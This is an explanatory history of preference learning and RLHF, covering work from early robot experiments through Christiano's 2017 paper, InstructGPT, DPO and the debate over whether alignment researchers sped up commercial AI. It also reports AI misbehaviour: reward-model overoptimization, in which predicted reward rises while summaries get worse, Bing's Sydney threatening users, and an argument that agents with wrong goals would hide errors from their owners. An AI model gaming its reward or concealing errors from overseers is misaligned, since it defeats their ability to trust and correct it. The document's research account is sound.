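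The feedback was mostly artificial as well. In the maze, the "expert" was a rule that preferred the robot that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Wilson's was a program that compared clips with a known good policy. Such experts make experiments easy to repeat, but they don't reproduce human boredom or changes of mind, and they can be built only where someone can already define good behavior. In 2013, however, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *On-board Robot Interactive Training* tested preference learning with a human expert on a physical robot, the e-puck. In 2015 Andras Kupcsik and colleagues used people's preferences to teach a robot arm to hand a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running.

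Many programs would also have needed too much human attention on larger tasks. Some needed a person to judge every trajectory they generated, and some couldn't reuse old answers after the policy changed. Akrour's program needed less attention, with about 70 trials for each demonstration in the maze, but its random search suited only small controllers. The search handled a few hundred adjustable numbers, though Wirth and colleagues put the usual limit for such searches at fewer than a hundred. They also knew of no method that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting points.

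Deep neural networks offered a way around the first obstacle because they can learn their own features from raw data. Researchers first trained them to play Atari games from screen images in 2013, two years after the first preference papers, which left little time to combine the two before 2017. The survey suggests that mainstream researchers could see this step. In its list of open problems, Wirth and colleagues propose that "recent successes from deep reinforcement learning" could help with more complex tasks, citing the Atari work but not Christiano. They submitted the survey in December 2016, six months before Christiano's preprint, but revised it in November 2017, so they may have added the proposal after seeing his results.

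## What did the 2017 paper on human preferences and its successors add?

By 2017, programs could learn from comparisons, but most could learn only a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network. They had in mind tasks such as scrambling an egg, where people can recognize a good result but would struggle to define it in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

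### Three processes running at once

The method trains two networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model predicts a reward from the agent's observation and action at each step. Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy plays a game or controls a simulated robot while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total predicted reward. The second process sends a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or reports that they can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to these answers. The policy therefore keeps learning from the current predictions while people are still judging earlier clips.

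The reward model scores individual steps, but people compare whole clips, so the program adds up the predicted rewards within each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Totals of 2 and 1 again give a probability of 0.731 that the first clip is preferred. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss over all the answers, the same logarithmic penalty that earlier researchers had used with the formula. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. One comparison can't show which moment made a clip better, but the same network scores every step of every clip, so moments that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high rewards.

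Early experiments led the team to add several refinements. They trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their outputs. The program generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked about those on which the three networks disagreed most. Because a network can memorize a few hundred answers, the team used regularization, a penalty on large weights. They set aside about 37% of the answers for each network and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

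"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Someone clicking through hundreds of clips will sometimes press the wrong key, however easy the question is. The assumption changes the predicted 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.708. The change matters more when one clip is obviously better, because the predicted probability can then never exceed 0.95. One careless click adds at most 3.0 to the loss, whereas without the assumption the loss would keep growing with the gap between the totals. Akrour's 2014 program also allowed for mistakes, but only when the difference was small enough.

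### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also removed other clues, for example by covering the score on the screen. With 700 human comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 artificial answers generated from the true reward, it did slightly better than with the reward itself, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give credit for behavior that usually leads to success later. On a task with a walking robot called Ant, human answers worked better than artificial ones. The instructions had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which proved useful.

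Results on seven Atari games were mixed. With artificial answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training on 5,500 human answers per game often worked about as well as training on 3,300 artificial ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress toward overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

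In the best-known demonstration, which had no predefined reward function, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the demonstrations don't show that an outsider could have taught the same behavior as quickly.

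In the other human experiments, mostly with contractors, people took three to five seconds per comparison, or 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues give the share as less than 1% in the preprint and about 0.1% in the conference proceedings. They estimated that one Atari run cost $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage, so even free labor would have cut the total by only about 60%.

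The team then removed parts of the method one at a time, using artificial answers. Collecting all the answers at the start worked poorly because the reward model learned only from the agent's clumsy early behavior. On Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Training on single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons to match the results. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. The new method could most easily do without careful choice of questions, to which Akrour and Wilson had devoted much of their ingenuity. On some tasks, asking about the pairs on which the networks disagreed was worse than asking about random pairs.

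### What changed from Akrour and Wilson

Akrour's program had already learned from an expert's judgments in the same basic loop, but the expert had to judge whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead, so they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They needed the extra comparisons because fitting a deep network takes far more data than fitting a short list of weights.

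The idea of using short clips came from Wilson and colleagues, but their method required both clips to start from the same situation. Christiano's clips could start anywhere, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no existing method that allowed this. Christiano's method handled the different starting points mostly by instructing contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore, for instance, whether one agent had more lives left. Allowing different starting points made the answers harder to interpret, but it let the program use any recording.

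The other components were also available. Burges had fitted a neural network to comparisons in 2005, and the reinforcement learning algorithms were standard ones with nearly standard settings. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, describes modern RLHF as a combination of three fields: the study of human preferences, reinforcement learning with its roots in control theory, and deep learning. Akrour and Wilson had already combined the first two, and the 2017 paper added the third. A competent programmer could have taken the basic loop from Akrour's papers. Training a deep policy and a deep reward model together, without errors in one corrupting the other, would still have required experiments more than a new principle.

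### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Christiano had been writing about human approval since at least December 2014, when he proposed an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. His agent would estimate how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and take the action with the highest estimate. He argued that this would make mistakes less dangerous. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its owner, whereas an agent whose overseer rates actions carelessly would just act carelessly. Knox and Stone's Tetris program already chose its moves by predicted human ratings, but Christiano was concerned with whether this rule would remain safe in machines as capable as people.

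Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, comes close to the 2017 design. It describes a hypothetical system that answers questions in ordinary language. If the system learns by imitating a database of human answers, a good answer that differs from the human one gets no credit. People could rate the system's own answers instead, but they would have to keep supplying new ratings because its answers change as it learns. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings while using its predictions to train the system. He also considered having people compare answers, since they may want to become stricter as the answers improve. He called the idea "very straightforward" but suspected that making it work well would be hard.

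He wanted cheaper feedback because he thought AI systems would be easier to control if people interacted with them more during training, and because the cost of human time was already holding back experiments on control. In *Reward engineering*, also on Arbital, he added that reinforcement learning would probably need complex stand-ins for expensive human judgments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Dario Amodei and others, presented a similar problem to machine-learning researchers under the name scalable oversight. The problem is how to train a system when the real objective is too expensive to check often. He and Amodei also co-wrote the 2017 paper, which is probably why it so strongly emphasizes how little of the behavior people had to judge.

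Akrour and Wilson also wanted to save experts' time, so both communities aimed to ask fewer questions. Unlike the earlier work, the essays look ahead to much more capable systems and to language. In 2018 Jan Leike, the second author of the 2017 paper, and colleagues made reward models the basis of a research agenda. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defines the alignment problem as creating agents that behave as their users intend.

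### Reward models for text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues including Christiano and Amodei, applied the method to language. The policy was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each token it generated was an action, and the reward came only once the text was complete. People picked the best of four possible texts, which requires a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing a text is e^r for that text divided by the sum of e^r for all four.

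A language model can raise its predicted reward by writing text unlike anything people have judged, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β ln(π/ρ)

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a summary that training has made ten times as likely loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the model's own texts is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the researchers rewarded positive sentiment without this penalty, the model wrote gibberish. The penalty is one of the most important parts of RLHF for language, but it was not in the 2017 paper. The researchers took it from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train models that generate music and dialogue.

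Five thousand comparisons per style were enough to train the model to continue stories cheerfully or with vivid description. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the labelers less than half the time.

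In another failure, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but it was now trained to produce the text people would rate lowest. Labelers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that while the researchers were asleep.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on the quality of the human judgments. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons between rounds of model training, because collecting answers continuously had made labelers' errors hard to catch. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

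The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the feedback about 65% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of human time than demonstrations. That would require a rival model trained on an equivalent number of high-quality human summaries, which the team couldn't afford to collect because the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours.

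The experiments also showed that optimizing for a learned reward helps only up to a point. As Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the KL penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. The team had cited long-term concerns about AI systems' aims as part of its motivation, and this result is a small example of what worried them.

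### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost any request, or prompt, that users gave GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and hired about 40 contractors. First, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. Third, the model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the team trained it to maximize the predicted reward minus a KL penalty. This step used proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

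| Work | Largest model trained | Human judgments | What each person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | 5,000 per style, up to 60,000 per summary task | Picked the best of four texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 64,832 | Picked the better of two summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Ranked four to nine answers |

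Contractors preferred the largest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the information provided, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not do significantly better on tests of social bias.

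Imitation, the first step, accounted for part of the gain. Labelers preferred the finished model's outputs to those of the model from the first step alone about 73% of the time. This is the paper's best estimate of what preferences added, although that stage also used more human data. Separately hired contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of its own labelers. It got worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step recovered most of that loss.

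Scaling up made the method simpler in some respects. InstructGPT used a single reward model instead of an ensemble, and its loss function made no allowance for random answers from raters. Most of its comparisons were of outputs from models trained only to imitate people, although the 2017 team had found it essential to keep collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behavior. This was probably less necessary for InstructGPT because its policy started as a capable language model and stayed close to it, instead of starting with random movements and changing completely during training.

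### What training kept and replaced by 2026

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had used to check their results. For a given reward and KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

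r = β ln(π/ρ) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and be fitted directly to people's choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made answer A 20 times as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 40, or 0.37, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A 59% of the time. If they prefer it more often, training increases that difference.

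*InstructionCP* (2024) lists DPO among several such methods. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a judgment of whether a single answer is desirable, not a comparison between answers. Knox and Stone's trainers gave similar feedback in 2008.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model replaces the human judge and picks the better of two answers according to principles written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as the same procedure with an AI system's choice probabilities in place of a person's. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, but any bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can carry over into the model it trains. Human judgments aren't perfectly reliable either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF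 papers don't report agreement between annotators in their method sections. The three OpenAI papers on language did report agreement, and Ziegler's low figures led Stiennon's team to change how it worked with labelers.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often skip preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model credit when an outside check confirms its answer, such as when a program passes its tests. This provides the kind of reward function whose absence motivated the 2017 work, but only for tasks where somebody can devise a check. For other tasks, some researchers score answers against written criteria, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which still cites the 2017 paper.

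Learned reward models remained in use alongside these methods. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) tests a new training technique both on problems with checkable answers and on RLHF. In the RLHF test, it uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to 700,000 preference pairs, to train a language model less than half that size. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still commonly model preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, whether they collect all the comparisons in advance or keep collecting them during training. The purpose of RLHF has changed more than its mathematics. Lambert observes that people who work on it now mostly try to improve a model's specific skills, and seldom measure how well the model matches particular human values.

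## How much sooner did preference training reach language models because of the alignment community?

OpenAI's alignment researchers published their first language model trained on human preferences in September 2019. By then, university groups had spent more than three years training translation, summarization and dialogue systems on ratings or comparisons of their output. How close those groups came to RLHF is the best evidence of how much later it would have reached language models without the alignment community.

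### Translation systems that learned from ratings

A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one. Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg University therefore looked for ways to train translation systems without reference translations. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016), Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy tuned a system using only a score for each translation it produced. Researchers call this bandit learning, meaning that the system gets no feedback on translations it didn't produce.

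Later that year, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) got its best results on language tasks from comparisons between pairs of outputs. In April 2017, two months before Christiano's preprint, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) used comparisons to train neural translation systems. In all this work, a program simulated the user's feedback by calculating it from reference data that the system had no access to.

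In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber made the artificial users more realistic. They measured how much real raters had disagreed about 7,200 translations and added similar noise to automatic scores. They also rounded the scores to a few levels and made some raters harsh or generous. With as much noise as real raters produced, the system still improved, but by about 30% less. The abstract, from July 2017, already uses the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback". The paper also shows Facebook's five-star form for rating translations, so at least one large company already had a way to collect such feedback.

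Feedback from real users was harder to learn from than simulated feedback. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to translated product titles. Bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their scores had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Some shoppers may have been rating the product or its photograph. Clicks were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the translation by how well its words matched the search.

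The Heidelberg group then tried more careful raters. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared translations in pairs. The team trained a neural reward model on these judgments and used its predictions to train the translation system by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's team took the same steps with GPT-2 sixteen months later.

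The system's score on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, rose only slightly, from 27.0 to 28.1. The reward model also used 90,000 translations that a program had scored. Kreutzer and colleagues took their formula for the comparisons from Christiano's 2017 paper, but the system reached only 27.8 with the reward model trained on comparisons, less than with the one trained on ratings. They therefore owed little of their success to that paper.

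### Summaries and conversations

In Darmstadt, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) trained a program to summarise sets of news articles by choosing sentences from them. Their method, *APRIL*, shares its name with Akrour's 2012 method. The program asked a user for 10 or 100 comparisons between possible summaries, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, and used the resulting ranking as the reward. Most of the users were simulated, and the experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer. Their 2019 follow-up, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, used neural reinforcement learning and found that real users could easily give reliable preferences.

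Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, came closer to what OpenAI was doing. They took 2,500 summaries that crowdworkers had already rated, turned the ratings into pairs, and trained a reward model on top of Google's BERT with the Bradley-Terry formula. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with at most 0.29 for ROUGE, the usual automatic score. Five readers gave summaries from a program trained on this reward an average rating of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for its strongest competitor. However, reinforcement learning taught the program only which sentences to select. In a second system that also rewrote the sentences, the rewriting part learned by imitation.

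In dialogue, Natasha Jaques had already developed the KL penalty that OpenAI's team borrowed. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots. They rewarded signs of enjoyment, such as cheerful replies, long conversations and the number of times a person typed "ha". One chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and wrote nonsense. Chatbots trained with it became polite and cheerful, but people didn't rate their conversations any higher than the original model's.

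| Work | Use of Christiano's 2017 paper | What it lacked compared with OpenAI's 2019 system |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not cited | Real raters and a reward model trained on their judgments |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay titles | Not discussed among earlier work | Reliable judgments |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, student raters | Formula for comparisons | A general-purpose language model |
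| Gao and colleagues, 2018 | Cited as one example of learning from preferences | A program that writes its own text |
| Böhm and colleagues | Not cited | Reinforcement learning for the part that writes |
| Jaques and colleagues | Cited as an approach that "does not scale" | A reward model trained on explicit judgments |

By September 2019 the academic groups had all the parts of RLHF for text, and one had combined them for translation, but none had applied them to a large general-purpose language model. Such models hardly existed before 2018, which delayed the alignment researchers too. Christiano has written that he and Alec Radford built a prototype with an older kind of language model in mid-2017, and that it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

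Dario Amodei later said that OpenAI scaled up its models because they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". If he is right, alignment researchers sped up preference training partly by helping to build the models it needed. Christiano disputes the stronger claim that GPT itself began as an alignment strategy.

### Who else had built it before ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has argued that RLHF was not bound to arrive when it did. He said that about a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, during which no other capabilities-focused lab set up its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

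OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after it published GPT-3, so the gap was longer than he said. But his claim about other labs is too strong. In March 2022 DeepMind described GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that it trained with human preferences to support its answers with quotations. In September it described Sparrow, a chatbot that it trained with reinforcement learning on people's preferences and on their judgments of whether Sparrow had broken a rule. DeepMind therefore had a working system eight months before ChatGPT, although it released neither model to the public.

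These projects had ties to OpenAI's. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of both papers, had led OpenAI's 2019 work on language before moving to DeepMind, and DeepMind's safety researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. So a narrower version of Habryka's claim is correct. Before ChatGPT, the organizations known to have applied RLHF to large general-purpose models were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and people from the alignment community led the work at all three.

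Google used human judgments without reinforcement learning in LaMDA, a chatbot model it described in January 2022. Crowdworkers rated responses for qualities such as how safe and interesting they were. Google trained the model to predict these ratings, then used the predictions to discard responses likely to be unsafe and pick the best of the rest. In 2021, Google had also trained a model called FLAN to follow instructions, using ordinary supervised learning on existing datasets. Google had read about RLHF and had plenty of money and expertise in reinforcement learning, but it chose other methods, perhaps because it saw little commercial reason to switch.

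### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, after other alignment researchers had blamed it for speeding up AI. His team had started before there was much money in the method, but he argued that its growing commercial importance made it more certain that others would have developed it once it mattered.

Christiano's main example was John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have turned to them without the earlier work on RLHF, and would then have found the same method or one equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted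 to make useful things. Habryka also wanted an example from an organization with no ties to AI safety.

Schulman's career supports part of each argument. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Amodei in 2016, and said he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 partly to focus on alignment. He was also the lead inventor of proximal policy optimization, which he developed for reinforcement learning in general and which OpenAI used for RLHF. He clearly had the skill to build an RLHF system without Christiano, but his interest in alignment makes him a poor example of what people outside the alignment community would have done.

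Habryka also accused alignment researchers of inconsistency. He recalled that in earlier conversations they had justified their work on RLHF by saying it might not happen otherwise, and said they were now claiming it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it, and that doing it sooner was valuable because harder alignment methods build on it. This position is coherent, but the community can take credit for RLHF arriving sooner only if it also accepts responsibility for the commercial effects of the earlier arrival.

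The two also disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. Habryka wrote, incorrectly, that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a newer, more capable model from its GPT-3.5 series, and had first trained it to imitate conversations in which people wrote both sides. Christiano attributed the success mostly to a free and convenient chat window and to progress that the public hadn't noticed. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka expected such dialogues to be much harder to produce, and doubted that they would keep a chatbot from saying the kind of offensive things that had ruined earlier chatbots.

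### How Microsoft trained its chatbot

Microsoft seemed to provide a test of this disagreement in February 2023, when it released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Habryka cited Sydney as an example of what a company gets from the best available alternative to RLHF, and called it economically unviable.

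His argument depends on how Microsoft trained the model. As evidence, he cited a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen under the LessWrong post *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Branwen guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Branwen later added that the absence of RLHF "has now been confirmed."

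On March 1, a Microsoft manager said that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" and different prompts. Microsoft was therefore using RLHF by then, as Habryka had predicted it would have to. The remark fits Branwen's account but doesn't establish what Microsoft had used in February.

Even if Branwen is right, Sydney is a poor test of supervised learning. It could search the web, so text that users published about it could end up in its prompt. It also repeated itself a lot. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not have this problem, although neither had gone through RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft's fine-tuning was bad even for supervised learning. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but remained skeptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still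 leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

### What the evidence can bound

The argument mixes up how much earlier the method existed, how much earlier products used it, and whether something else would have worked as well. The dates are most informative about the method. In May 2018, the Heidelberg group trained a text generator using a reward model fitted to human judgments, before OpenAI published anything similar for language. So the alignment community was not the first to use the method for text generation in general.

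OpenAI was the first to apply preference training to a large general-purpose language model, in September 2019, and no unconnected group is known to have done the same before ChatGPT, about three years later. That gap doesn't measure OpenAI's lead, because once OpenAI had published its results, nobody had any reason to discover the method independently. A long wait for a second discovery seems unlikely, since Böhm and colleagues released a paper the same month that didn't build on Christiano's and suggested applying their idea to translation and dialogue. OpenAI had already made versions of GPT-2 public, and some academic group would probably have combined the idea with GPT-2, but the dates don't put a limit on how long this would have taken.

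The evidence about products is weaker. According to OpenAI's list of its models, it trained text-davinci-002, its main instruction-following model for much of 2022, by supervised learning. The version trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-003, came out in the same week as ChatGPT. No rival had a comparable product, so OpenAI had some lead, but it is unknown how large that lead would have been without the alignment community. Meta released Llama 2, which it had trained with RLHF, eight months after ChatGPT. This shows how quickly a large company could copy a published method once it wanted to, but not when companies would have wanted to if ChatGPT had never appeared.

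In an exchange with Habryka, Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. These guesses are about ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition, so they can't be used as estimates of how much sooner preference training arrived.

The evidence about substitutes for reinforcement learning is more direct. At eBay, Kreutzer and colleagues took the translations that users had responded to well and trained on them as if they were correct. They were surprised to find this simple method "very hard to beat", although they eventually improved on it with a reward based on searches. OpenAI similarly trained text-davinci-002 to imitate both human-written answers and model outputs that labelers had given the highest rating. Christiano said that the comparisons he had seen between it and text-davinci-003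 showed a real but modest benefit from reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT experiments showed a clearer gain over imitation alone, but the reinforcement learning used extra human data.

A later experiment at Meta supports Christiano's view. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 65% of the time. The two models started from different base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it shows that imitation alone could produce a competitive assistant.

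These comparisons mostly measure the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Habryka was more concerned with how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and Sydney is the only case either side offered. A fair test would train the same base model with each method, using equal amounts of human labor, and expose both versions to hostile users. Without such a test, supervised learning looks like a good substitute for preference training in making a chatbot helpful, but its ability to make one safe to release is unproven. It also only partly avoids human feedback, because text-davinci-002 still depended on people's ratings of a model's outputs.

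## What was known about shortcuts before goal misgeneralization was named?

Psychologists knew long before machine learning that a correct answer can come from the wrong rule. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at shows in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small movements his trainer made unknowingly.

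One popular machine-learning story about shortcuts is an urban legend, according to Gwern Branwen, who searched for its origin. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather. By 2020, researchers had measured many real cases of models learning shortcuts.

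### Measured cases in pictures and text

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 well-known image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even when the pictures were cropped to show only cars, it picked the right dataset out of five 61% of the time. One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

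These differences hurt programs that learned from a single dataset. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Average precision, which is high when a program ranks pictures with cars above those without, was 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. Relative to the original score, the drop ranged from 7% to 73%. More than a decade later, another team repeated the guessing game with a modern network and three much larger datasets. The network guessed right about 85% of the time, so bigger collections had not removed the differences.

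The familiar example of cows on grass comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, but it is only an illustration based on a few photographs they gave to a commercial recognition service. Their measurements used pictures of wild animals in the American Southwest, taken by fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on new pictures from those ten and from nine others. It misclassified 19% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the wider background is probably not the only cause. Lighting and camera type also differed between locations.

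*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical case in which the misleading clue was the hospital. The researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, was 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

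Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1% of the NIH scans. As a result, about 92% of the test scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would have an AUC of 0.86, the average of these two shares. A separate network could identify either hospital's scans more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

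This showed that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on scans from the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

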